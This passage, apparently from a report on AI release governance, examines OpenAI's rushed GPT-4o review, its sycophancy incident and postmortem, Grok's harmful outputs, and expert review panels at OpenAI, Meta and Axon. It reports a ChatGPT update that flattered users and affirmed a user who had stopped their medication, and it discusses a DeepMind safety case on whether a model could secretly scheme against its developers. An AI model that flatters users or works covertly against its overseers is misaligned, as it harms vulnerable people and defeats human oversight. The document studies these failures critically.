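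The party is weaker evidence than it looks, because companies plan events in advance and OpenAI's fallback plan let it launch some version of GPT-4o whatever the tests found. The plan was a good idea because managers find it much easier to swap models than to cancel a launch, so a bad result would have met less resistance. But it still depended on somebody noticing a bad result, and the people responsible for that had a few days to do it.

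Accounts of this episode often quote two former employees. Jan Leike, who had helped lead a team on the long-term safety of AI, resigned days after the launch and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". William Saunders, a former research engineer, described "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates. He had resigned in February, before GPT-4o, so he did not witness the squeezed week, but the earlier pattern he described makes it less likely that the week was a one-off.

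Many employees had expected GPT-4o to pass, and nobody in the Post's account claimed that it was capable of catastrophic harm, so the launch is a poor test of whether the procedure could stop a dangerous model. But it was the first time the procedure had to fit a fixed date, and OpenAI kept the date and shortened the review, as NASA had before the Columbia disaster. The Preparedness representative recognised the danger of getting used to this, telling the Post, "After that, we said, 'Let's not do it again.'"

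The public saw the evidence even later. OpenAI published the GPT-4o system card, its report on the model's tests and risks, in August 2024, three months after the launch, according to the company's list of these reports.

### From months to days

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), a chronology of the company's decisions that spring, says OpenAI also cut the resources for these tests. When Obsolete asked about the report, OpenAI's spokesperson replied that "our safety practices continue to be really rigorous" and that descriptions of reduced testing were not "very fair". The spokesperson pointed to the new version of the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI had published that day.

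The framework argues for faster tests. OpenAI said it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so it needed automated tests that could keep up. It would still do occasional "deep dives", in which experts try to get dangerous help out of a model or outside organisations run slower studies. If a computer can run in an afternoon the tests that used to take a team a month, a company can shorten the test period without losing anything.

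But automation helps only with questions somebody has already thought to ask. Testers also have to search for problems nobody expected, and their success depends heavily on time. If a team has a 10% chance each day of finding a particular hidden flaw, it has a 96% chance of finding it within thirty days but only a 52% chance within seven. The real odds for any model are unknown, and a larger team could make up some of the difference. OpenAI's answer would be more convincing if it had published how many hours experts spent on each model before and after the change.

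Two releases that year also came out before their safety reports. OpenAI launched Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes up what it finds, on 2 February 2025, and said it would publish a system card, its safety report, before expanding access. It published the report weeks after the launch and described the product there as a frontier model, the kind for which it had promised to publish test results. The first users had to do without the report, although a limited first release is a reasonable way to learn about a new product.

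GPT-4.1 followed on 14 April without a system card. OpenAI told the news site TechCrunch that the model would not get a separate one because it was "not a frontier model". According to CyberScoop, the company also argued that its framework applies only to releases with a plausible chance of reaching a danger threshold that existing safeguards do not cover. It also cited a 2023 post in which it had promised to give priority in safety testing to models more powerful than any others in the industry.

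OpenAI may have tested GPT-4.1 without publishing a report, and the model may well have posed no new catastrophic risk. But OpenAI had advertised it as a significant improvement on GPT-4o in areas such as coding. Every company will have models that it sells as new but that arguably have not changed enough to need a safety review. Whoever classifies these models controls much of the safety process, so the SAG's final say over unclear cases matters. OpenAI did not say whether the SAG had decided how to classify GPT-4.1.

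Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, was "overall happy" with the new framework but accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments". He meant an earlier promise to test versions of a model specially trained for dangerous tasks, such as bioengineering. These versions show what a determined expert might get out of a model, and they take extra work to build. Ten days after the framework came out, OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that flattered users so much that the company had to withdraw it, though that problem was outside the catastrophic risks the framework covers.

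### Should the panel be able to say no?

A serious argument for OpenAI's arrangement is that everyone knows whom to blame when the chief executive decides. The framework makes that person responsible for "accepting any residual risks", which is clearer than NASA's long list of signatures before a launch. A panel of unnamed employees with a veto could make responsibility unclear in the same way. Its members might also refuse too often, since they would take the blame for a disaster but get little credit for a useful product.

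Speed is another reason to let leaders act without a panel's agreement, but only when they are stopping a model. If a model turns out to be dangerous on a Saturday night, the chief executive should be able to withdraw it without waiting for a quorum. A panel that could block any decision by failing to meet might delay an urgent repair as easily as a reckless launch. OpenAI could require the SAG's agreement to release a model and let anyone senior withdraw one, without slowing its response to an emergency.

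The case for giving a safety panel the power to block a release begins with the pressure on the people who would otherwise decide. At the GPT-4o launch, OpenAI's leaders had set the date, appointed the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) and kept the final decision, while also having to answer to customers and investors. The chief executive was in much the same position as Uber's head of operations, who was also its safety manager.

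OpenAI would presumably reply that the directors can overrule the chief executive. Toner's complaint weakens that reply, because directors cannot correct a decision if they have wrong information about it. Altman's removal in November 2023 weakens it too, because the directors used their strongest power and he was back within days after staff objected. Delaying a release by one or two weeks would be a much smaller step and therefore easier to defend, which is a reason to prefer a routine power to hold a release over a power to remove the person who ordered it.

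A veto would not have fixed everything in these cases. It would not have affected the test in India if nobody brought that test to the panel. With GPT-4o, a SAG with a veto and the same few days to read the results would probably have approved the launch, because it would not have had time to find a reason to block it. The chief executive also appoints members for a year at a time and can choose not to reappoint them, which gives them an obvious reason to be agreeable.

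Blocking authority is still worth having, provided the panel also gets a guaranteed minimum time to review the results and members whom the chief executive cannot quietly replace. The Safety and Security Committee is the natural body to hold this authority, since its chair is not an employee and OpenAI has already said the committee can delay a release. The company could make that power routine by holding every release the SAG has advised against until the committee has read the advice and the chief executive's written reasons for rejecting it. The chief executive would remain accountable, and launches that everyone agreed on would not be delayed.

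## Written reviews after faulty updates to ChatGPT and Grok

Software companies were writing incident reviews, which they call postmortems, long before chatbots existed. Google's *Postmortem Culture* explains how engineers write them. After any serious failure, Google's engineers record what happened, the damage, the cause and how to prevent it from happening again. They decide in advance which events require a review, so nobody has to argue about it afterwards. For example, they require one when they roll back a release or when monitoring fails, which usually means that a person had to find the fault.

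A review of a failed safety checkpoint needs a timeline that starts with the first warning, which may have come well before the launch. It should also explain why each checkpoint missed the fault, because a company that skipped a test needs a different remedy from one that ran the test and ignored the result.

Each promised change then needs an owner and a date. If a company writes only "We will improve our tests", nobody is responsible for doing it. It could instead write "The evaluation team will add a test for false praise by 1 June, and no update goes out without passing it." A colleague can then check in June whether the test exists, and in December whether it has caught anything. Companies can easily skip the December check, because by then everyone is busy with another release.

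### Reviews without blame

Google's reviews are "blameless", meaning that their writers assume everyone involved meant well and did the right thing with the information they had. The practice began in healthcare and aviation, where mistakes can kill. It is based on the idea that people who expect punishment will hide their mistakes. In 2014 a Google engineer told a company-wide meeting how his release had taken down a critical service for four minutes. He received applause and two bonuses because he had reversed the change immediately. Google says this culture has reduced outages but gives no figures, so the claim is best read as the opinion of experienced practitioners.

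Blameless review suits a case like Uber's, because a reviewer who stopped after blaming the operator for looking at her phone would never have asked why she was alone in the car.

The objection to blameless reviews is that they also spare the people who decided to launch. These reviews assume that everyone did the right thing with what they knew. That assumption fits an engineer who triggered a fault that no test could have shown him, but it may be false for an executive who read a warning and launched anyway. A reviewer who keeps to it will tend to describe a bad decision as a gap in the process.

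I think the objection is right about senior decisions, but answering it doesn't require punishing anyone. Reviewers can identify the role of the person who made the decision, what that person had been told and why they went ahead, and leave discipline to somebody else.

### How a flattering model passed OpenAI's checks

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that it praised almost anything. It told one user that a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential. When another wrote that they had stopped taking their medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, ChatGPT replied, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." AI researchers call this sycophancy, which means seeking a person's approval at the expense of honesty or that person's interests.

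OpenAI first published a short statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and followed it on 2 May with an incident review, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Willison (2025), a blogger, had called the statement "relatively thin" but compared the review to "a good outage postmortem".

OpenAI's engineers update a model by having it write answers, scoring those answers, and adjusting the model towards the ones that score well. The score combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also made changes involving the chatbot's memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main signal, which had been holding flattery in check.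 As in Rasmussen's ferry example, nobody could see the combined effect of the changes.

The update then went through OpenAI's usual checks.

| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations (fixed sets of test questions) | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good, but no test measured sycophancy |
| Spot checks by in-house experts | How the model feels to talk to | Some testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off |
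| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | OpenAI reported no failure |
| A/B tests (comparisons of two versions on live users) | Thumbs up or down, preferences between answers, and usage | The small group of users who tried it seemed to like it |

OpenAI ran the A/B tests after the safety checks. Its separate tests for catastrophic risks were not designed to catch flattery.

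The safety evaluations that could block a launch mostly tested what a malicious user could get out of the model, but the danger here was to an ordinary user who wanted reassurance. OpenAI did have some tests of the model's own misbehaviour, such as deception, but had used them more to track progress than to block releases. The Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models, said "don't be sycophantic", but OpenAI did not require anyone to measure whether a new version followed this rule before release. A test would not have been hard to find, since OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022 and Georgetown Law pointed to two public collections of test questions on sycophancy.

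The A/B test's deeper flaw was that it measured nearly the same thing as the new training signal. Suppose a user asks whether to leave a steady job to open a cereal cafe. One version of the model calls the plan brilliant, and the other asks about the rent. The user gives the first a thumbs-up, and if the cafe fails a year later, no one at OpenAI connects the failure to that rating. Training on thumbs-up data pushes a model towards the first answer, and a test that counts thumbs-up will then show an improvement. A good A/B result was therefore weak evidence that the update was sound, yet OpenAI relied on it more than on any other evidence.

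OpenAI described its final choice as whether to withhold the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers" or trust the good test results. It launched the update because users had responded well, and later said this was "the wrong call". Like the engineers during Columbia's last flight, the testers had to prove that there was a danger. OpenAI went with the favourable results because nobody had written down how much a tester's unease should count against them.

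By Sunday 27 April the fault was obvious. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring an earlier version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

### What OpenAI left out

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation published later that year, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some of them unnamed. OpenAI called the update HH internally. Four employees said that users in the A/B test preferred HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. The return rate had become an important measure for the product team.

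OpenAI listed "usage patterns" among the things an A/B test shows, but did not discuss whether it had a commercial reason to like this result. The episode looks like an unusually pure case of feature pressure, because the flattery that was the fault may also have helped make the product more popular.

The two accounts also differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing, and that some testers were more worried about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to validate users and to keep them talking. Three employees said the team had set up a channel on Slack, the office messaging service, to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the team discussed the problem without formally reporting it. In that case, the team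 had a specific warning, not just a vague one, but the process failed to get it to the person deciding. The reporters also wrote that the team's check came after the A/B test, so the team would have objected when the company already had a winning version.

The most serious omission concerns the version that OpenAI restored, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported was also sycophantic. Staff called this late-March version GG, and OpenAI said it gave "more balanced responses". Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too flattering. According to the reporters, OpenAI did not go back further because it did not want to lose GG's gains in maths, science and coding.

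There had also been signs in March, when Altman and other leaders received strange emails from people who believed ChatGPT had understood them as no human had, or was revealing the mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. OpenAI's review began its timeline on 24 April, so it covered a fault that lasted a few days. A milder form of that fault stayed in the default model until GPT-5 replaced the model in August. If the timeline had begun with the emails, the review would have described HH as the worst case of an existing problem.

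The difference matters because the harm people describe mostly involves long relationships with the chatbot. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. These cases don't establish that the chatbot caused the crises. HH was available for less than a week, so it cannot explain people who came back every day through the spring and summer.

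### What became of the promises

OpenAI promised six changes to its process, none with a named owner or a deadline. The evidence about them is uneven.

| Promise in May 2025 | Public evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Treat problems such as deception or personality as grounds to block a launch, even if A/B tests look good | Apparently no example of a ChatGPT update held back because testers disliked its personality |
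| Let volunteers try some updates early, in an "alpha" phase | Little evidence either way, and OpenAI promised it only "in some cases" |
| Give spot checks more weight in the final decision | Hard for outsiders to see |
| Improve offline evaluations and A/B tests | OpenAI now reports measurements of sycophancy |
| Test more thoroughly whether models follow the Model Spec | Some overlap with the sycophancy measurements, but little evidence on the rest |
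| Announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations | By July 2025, only high-level summaries of the sycophancy fixes |

The promise about tests has the best support. OpenAI said that GPT-5 cut sycophancy by more than two-thirds compared with its predecessor, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, which summarised a Wall Street Journal report of October 2026. The figure is OpenAI's own, but the company could not have calculated it without a test of the kind it lacked in April 2025. Researchers from City University of New York and King's College London also judged GPT-5.2 much safer than GPT-4o, and Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, found a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, less likely to reinforce beliefs that might be delusional.

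These studies show that the models improved, but not what OpenAI would do if its testers' judgment again conflicted with its metrics, which was the decision it got wrong. Georgetown Law noted in July 2025 that the company had not arranged independent verification of its fixes, and asked who was accountable for authorising the release. OpenAI had written that "we" decided to launch. Hill and Valentino-DeVries named Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, as the person overseeing the update, but did not say who made the final decision.

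The commercial pressure continued. Some users complained that GPT-5 was cold. In October 2025, Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen", according to four employees. He wrote that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included 5% more daily users by the end of the year. This didn't break a promise, since a company can want more users and still listen to its testers. But a tester who objected to an engaging update that November would have met the same argument as in April, now backed by a growth target and a year-end deadline.

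Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous", and presents it as evidence that the product was dangerous. In June 2026, 42 states demanded OpenAI's records on sycophancy and on how it keeps users engaged, according to eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*. OpenAI said it was cooperating.

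Eight states then sued OpenAI on 14 October (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). They allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust and then abused that trust, for example by reinforcing delusions. OpenAI replied that no system can be perfect and that it has "industry-leading" protections for different ages (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026).

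These are allegations, and the accounts of them do not show whether OpenAI kept its promises about releases. The subpoenaed records might, because they could show who approved HH and whether the blocking rule has ever affected a decision. The lawsuits also give every AI company a reason to publish less. An engineer who writes frankly about a mistake may now expect to be quoted in a complaint, and the company's lawyers will certainly expect it. A vague statement is safer for the company but nearly useless to anyone trying to prevent the same mistake.

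### Grok and the "unauthorized modification"

xAI has published much thinner explanations of failures by its chatbot, Grok, which answers users on Musk's social network X. In the early hours of 14 May 2025, somebody changed Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives along with each user's message. Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about other things. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" that violated its internal policies, as reported in Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

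xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, review changes more rigorously, and monitor Grok around the clock, Gonzales reported in eWeek. The stricter review was meant to stop employees from changing the prompt without approval. These were sensible responses to the failure xAI described, and the company did publish the prompts.

Engadget pointed out that xAI did not say what had happened to the people responsible. A blameless review can reasonably omit that, but it must explain how the change got through. According to *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*, xAI did not disclose this either. It also did not specify the new checks, so outsiders could not tell whether they would prevent a similar change.

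This was the second time xAI had blamed an unauthorised change for an incident. The first was in February, as The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) noted. The obvious question for a review in May was why xAI had not learned enough from the February incident to prevent a repeat. The Decoder also reported that Grok had questioned the historical consensus on the Holocaust's death toll, and that xAI had not clarified whether the same change was responsible.

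Grok produced antisemitic posts in July 2025, less than two months after xAI promised new controls in May, and xAI responded by reversing changes to Grok's prompt. Whether the controls should have prevented this depends on who approved the changes. If an employee had again altered the prompt without permission, the controls failed. If xAI's managers had approved the wording, a rule against unauthorised edits would not have applied. A reviewer with the authority to reject the new prompt could still have stopped it, but only by testing it on provocative questions before it went live. Publishing prompts helps outsiders work out what went wrong, but it does not require anyone to test them before release.

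### The sexualised images

The failure of late 2025 and early 2026 was larger and had little to do with prompts. Users of X gave Grok photographs of real people, including children, and it undressed them on request. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more, citing the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group.

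X's safety team responded in January by warning that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content "will suffer the same consequences" as for other illegal content, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Holding those users responsible is fair, but the warning does not cover why Grok carried out the requests, which an incident review would have to establish first.

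Controls on prompt changes would not have prevented the scandal, because nobody needed to tamper with the prompt. The relevant checkpoint was a safety review of the image tool before release, involving someone who knows how people abuse such tools. In Vergnolle's view, the systemic risk rules in the EU's Digital Services Act should also have helped prevent the scandal.

The failure of xAI's round-the-clock monitoring is harder to excuse. xAI had promised this monitoring so that it could respond faster when its automated systems missed a problem. It should have found thousands of sexualised images of children posted on a sister company's public network. Either the monitoring did not cover images, or it missed these, or it raised an alarm and nobody acted quickly enough. xAI could have said which of these happened, and its engineers could have used the answer to decide what to fix.

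Regulators have since been asking some of these questions. In October 2026, Ofcom (2026), the UK's communications regulator, said it had used its legal powers to examine how X assessed the risk of illegal content and handled users' reports. It had not yet decided whether X broke the law. While doing so, Ofcom found that some accounts could see pornography on X without proving their age, and X changed its service in response. X had apparently not found or fixed this problem itself, which is a reason to have someone outside a company carry out part of a review.

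*UK regulator reviews X's compliance as Grok faces new restrictions* (2026) reports that Reuters found Grok would still make sexualised images of people even when users explicitly said the subjects had not consented. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, has added further restrictions for British users of the separate Grok app, including a block on making pornography.

### Putting the old fault through the new process

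One test of an incident review is whether anyone would have to decide differently if the same evidence arrived again. OpenAI's review does fairly well on this test. If HH again had high scores and uneasy testers, the new rule would let somebody block it. xAI's promises might have stopped another rogue edit in May, but they made nobody responsible for rejecting a bad prompt that a manager liked, or an image tool that undressed children.

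OpenAI's rule, "We commit to blocking launches," still does not specify who blocks them or how many worried testers it takes. A stronger version would let the head of the Model Behavior team hold an update for a week, and require whoever overruled that hold to sign a written reason. This would delay a few updates, including some good ones. That seems a small drawback for a product with hundreds of millions of users, particularly since the April 2025 update contained nothing that anyone urgently needed.

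Both companies could also test their new rules without waiting for another failure. OpenAI could include HH, or a model with a similar flaw, among the candidates for a future update without telling the reviewers. xAI could ask an employee to try changing Grok's prompt without approval, and have testers ask the image tool to undress a photo of a colleague who has agreed to the test. If the old fault gets through, the company has not fixed the process that allowed it, even though it has explained the failure.

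## Domain experts on review panels at OpenAI, Meta and Axon

The argument for putting domain experts on a review panel is that engineers know how a system fails, domain experts know how the failure affects people, and neither group reliably sees what the other sees. A panel of only engineers or only psychologists would therefore miss dangers that a mixed panel would catch.

Domain experts may help a company notice a danger, but whether the company acts on it depends on how much power the experts have. Some can only hear the plan and comment on it. Others have enough influence that the company usually changes its plans when they object, but only experts with blocking authority can stop a plan. A press release about a new expert panel could refer to any of these arrangements.

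### OpenAI's well-being council

OpenAI introduced its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI on 14 October 2025. At the time, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself that April, were suing the company, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. ICT&health's *OpenAI establishes welfare council for ChatGPT* (2025) reported that the council had eight members from psychology and technology. They included a researcher on young people's use of social media, a neuroscientist who studies AI and child development, and a health philanthropist who had started out as a paediatrician.

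None of the members of OpenAI's wellness council specialised in suicide prevention, as *OpenAI unveils “wellness” council; suicide prevention expert not included* reported. A panel's members can know a great deal about well-being without any of them specialising in the harm in question. OpenAI did have clinicians with experience of crisis intervention, but they belonged to a separate network of physicians who tested how ChatGPT responded to people in distress.

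The council advises OpenAI, but "we remain responsible for the decisions we make," the company wrote in *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025). OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* lists product, research and policy decisions as subjects for the council's advice, so that advice can cover new features.

OpenAI has taken expert advice on some things. Before the council was formally established, its future members helped the company choose which parental controls to build first and influenced the tone of the messages parents receive when a teenager seems to be in distress. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), work with more than 170 mental health experts reduced the responses that fell short of the company's standards by 65–80%. OpenAI both set those standards and measured the results, but a reduction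 of that size suggests the experts had real influence.

All of this was advice on how to build something OpenAI already wanted, which is the easiest kind to accept. OpenAI was slower to act on at least one suggestion that might have reduced use of its product. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that safety researchers had the idea of reminding users to take breaks, but it was not taken up until months later.

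### The dispute over adult mode

The council faced a harder test within hours of its introduction, when Altman announced on X that ChatGPT would soon write erotica for verified adults. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, a summary of a Wall Street Journal investigation, he had not warned his staff and had suggested that erotic content would increase growth and revenue. Nolan (2025) noted in *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’* that competitors, including xAI, already offered more explicit chatbots. The pressure to release the feature also came with a deadline, since OpenAI first planned to launch it in December 2025.

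The feature, which people came to call adult mode, raised problems that required different kinds of expertise. OpenAI's engineers had spent years training models to avoid sexual content, and found it hard to reverse this selectively. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reports that when the engineers used training data that included sexual material, the models also produced illegal scenarios that were difficult to filter out. A psychologist could not have predicted that problem. The council's members worried that lonely users might become dependent on a chatbot that behaved like a lover, which no filter would catch.

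OpenAI planned to keep children out with software that guesses a user's age, but at one point it was mistaking about 12% of minors for adults, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s Bid to Allow X-rated Talk Is Freaking Out Its Own Advisers*, a reprint of the Journal's report. ChatGPT has roughly 100 million users under 18 each week, so that rate would let in about 12 million of them. Making the software stricter would cause it to treat more adults as children, which adults were already complaining about. An engineer can work out how many mistakes of each kind a given setting would produce, but it takes someone who knows adolescents to judge how bad it is for a 14-year-old to be mistaken for an adult.

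The adult mode case mostly supports the premises, but OpenAI did not need an outside council to find out that the danger existed. Its own staff had listed compulsive use, emotional over-reliance, a drift towards more extreme content and the loss of offline relationships as risks of the feature. Those risks overlap heavily with what the council said. The company had hired mental health experts, so the list may reflect their knowledge rather than the engineers'.

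In January 2026, OpenAI's representatives told the council at a meeting that the company was going ahead with the plan despite members' earlier reservations. The members were furious and unanimously opposed it. One of them, referring to users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach." This account comes from unnamed people familiar with the meeting. OpenAI's spokeswoman did not dispute it in the Journal's report. She said the feature would be limited to text, the company's age prediction performed about as well as the rest of the industry's, and the company had a plan to monitor long-term effects.

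OpenAI kept working with the council. At the end of February 2026, the company said in *An update on our mental health-related work* that it was consulting council members on a feature that would let adults name a trusted contact.

In early March, OpenAI delayed adult mode again, having already moved it from December to the first quarter. A spokesperson quoted in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays 'Adult Mode' for ChatGPT* said the company wanted to focus on work that mattered to more users, and did not mention the council. The Journal's sources said internal concerns and technical problems had also contributed to the delay. Later that month, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the feature indefinitely. In September, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that it still had no launch date.

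### Who stopped adult mode?

OpenAI shelved the feature, which was the outcome the council wanted, and its explanation resembles the council's argument. The company said it would first do long-term research on the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachments.

But OpenAI had known the council's unanimous view in January and carried on. By late March it also faced technical problems, staff objections and press coverage of the dispute. Some investors had asked why it would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside," and The Next Web suggested this might have been the decisive objection. The risk was easy to see because at least eight lawsuits blamed ChatGPT for users' deaths.

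Most likely, the council's opposition was not enough by itself but made everyone else's more persuasive. An investor who is unsure about a product will take objections more seriously when the company's own advisers have called it dangerous. The council had some influence, but this depended partly on somebody telling a reporter about a private meeting. If adult mode had been expected to make a lot of money, the same advice might have changed nothing.

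Ryan Beiermeister, then OpenAI's vice president of product policy, spoke out against adult mode, and the company later fired her, according to Thubron in *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier*. OpenAI says it dismissed her over a sex discrimination case, not her opposition. She denies the allegation. Outsiders cannot tell from this whether her opposition contributed to her firing.

### Meta's chatbot rules

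Meta is an awkward case for the argument because people from several professions had approved its flawed chatbot rules. In August 2025, Reuters reported on an internal document of more than 200 pages that gave Meta's staff and contractors rules for what its chatbots could say. The rules permitted romantic or sensual conversations with children. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved it, and so had the company's chief ethicist.

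Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the examples were erroneous and inconsistent with the company's policies, which prohibited sexualised content about children. Meta removed the examples after Reuters asked about them. Stone also acknowledged that the company had enforced its rules inconsistently.

Almost any parent, not just a child-safety specialist, would have objected to that passage, so a lack of specialist knowledge is a poor explanation for what happened. If Stone was right, several departments signed a document that contradicted the company's own policy. Perhaps each department read it for its own purposes, the lawyers for legal exposure and the engineers for instructions they could apply. A specialist helps mainly because they are the one person whose job is to read every page and ask how it would affect a child. An ethicist with a general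 brief and 200 pages to approve is much less able to do this.

Meta, meanwhile, was reducing the role of people in its reviews. NPR reported in May 2025, citing internal documents, that the company planned to automate up to 90% of its assessments of risks to privacy and society. Under the old system, a new feature needed approval from human reviewers before release, so they could in practice block it. Under the new system, a product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an immediate decision from software, with a list of requirements to meet before launch. Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and would keep human experts for new and complex ones. But the documents showed it was also considering automating reviews in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. In October 2025, news outlets reported that Meta was cutting jobs in its risk organisation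 as automated checks took over more of the work.

Some of this is sensible. A minor colour change doesn't need a psychologist's approval, and software can apply a rule consistently across thousands of features. The weak point is the questionnaire, because the product team fills it in. Suppose a team gives a chatbot a warmer voice, and the questions cover whether the feature collects new data, shows adverts or changes who can contact a child. The team truthfully answers no to everything and launches that afternoon. A specialist in adolescent mental health might have asked how long teenagers would stay up talking to it. If engineers do not reliably see what a failure does to people, a system that relies on their reports will miss the same effects while approving features faster.

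### Axon's ethics board

For a while, Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, gave outside experts more influence than OpenAI or Meta did. It set up an AI ethics board in 2018 with members from fields such as law, policing, civil liberties and computer science. In 2019 the board advised against putting facial recognition on body cameras because the technology was not yet reliable enough, and Axon publicly agreed not to. The board could not force Axon to follow its advice, but it published its reasoning, so ignoring the advice would have been embarrassing for the company.

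The board later spent about a year considering whether police should test a drone armed with a Taser. In spring 2022 it voted 8–4 against even a limited trial, but set out the controls it would want if Axon went ahead. On 24 May, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company was developing Taser drones to stop school shootings.

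This product, which would have placed drones in schools and used live camera feeds to watch for attacks, was very different from the one the board had examined. Members had urged the company not to announce it, and nine of them resigned in protest. By the time they published their resignation statement on 6 June, Smith had said Axon would pause the project. He also said it was unfortunate that members had withdrawn before the company could address their technical questions.

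The split vote shows that the experts were not simply hostile to the idea. Four of the twelve thought a narrow trial might be justified, reasoning that a drone with a Taser could sometimes save a life that a police officer with a gun would take. The board separated a version some members could accept from versions they could not, as a mixed panel should. Smith made his announcement without drawing that distinction, under the pressure of a terrible event and a strong wish to respond to it.

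Resigning worked better than voting had, but members could do it only once, and it left Axon to handle the next question without most of the people who had understood the last one. Axon later formed a new Ethics and Equity Advisory Council. In December 2025, the Associated Press reported that police in Edmonton, Canada, were testing Axon body cameras that could match faces against a watch list. Facial recognition had improved since 2019, so the trial did not necessarily contradict the old board's advice, but that board was no longer there to judge whether Axon had met the condition it had set.

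### What outside reviewers need to see

Smith's complaint about unanswered technical questions raises the practical issue of how much information an outsider needs to give useful advice. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) offers a detailed answer. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In the one under review, Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly working against its developers, because it lacked the necessary stealth and awareness of its own situation.

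Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months. They worked mostly from what DeepMind had published, and the company gave them little help beyond a clarification at the start and comments on a draft at the end. They praised DeepMind for publishing a clear argument at all, then listed what they could not establish. A panel of psychologists reviewing a chatbot could use the same list.

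| What reviewers need | What was unclear in DeepMind's case | What it would mean for adult mode |
|---|---|---|
| The decision at stake | Whether DeepMind used the case to decide on deployment or wrote it as research | Whether the council is advising on launching the feature or only on its design |
| The exact system | Whether it covered the language model alone or also its tools, memory and guardrails | The versions of ChatGPT and the age-prediction software that would go live |
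| Where people will use it | Whether "internal deployment" meant a few teams or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees | How many minors use ChatGPT, and in which countries |
| The evidence | What supported the claim that ordinary oversight stops people from causing severe harm | How often the software mistakes a child for an adult, and how OpenAI measured this |
| What would overturn the conclusion | Which behaviour in the model would make the case invalid | The error rate above which OpenAI would not launch |

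The last row matters most for a product that keeps changing. DeepMind assumed in its argument that the model lacked certain abilities. The reviewers pointed out that some of these abilities are also commercially useful, so the company would be working to add them. An expert who approves a system therefore needs to know what would later cancel that approval.

The review also supports the premise that insiders miss things. DeepMind had assumed that employees under normal oversight cannot cause severe harm, so an AI would need exceptional stealth to do so. The reviewers, who drew on methods from other safety-critical industries, answered with two accidents. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after releasing bad code. Nobody involved had to hide anything.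 (The Knight Capital loss falls short of the $1 billion the reviewers had themselves set as the threshold for severe financial harm, but CrowdStrike's update comfortably exceeds it.)

### Two complaints about expert panels

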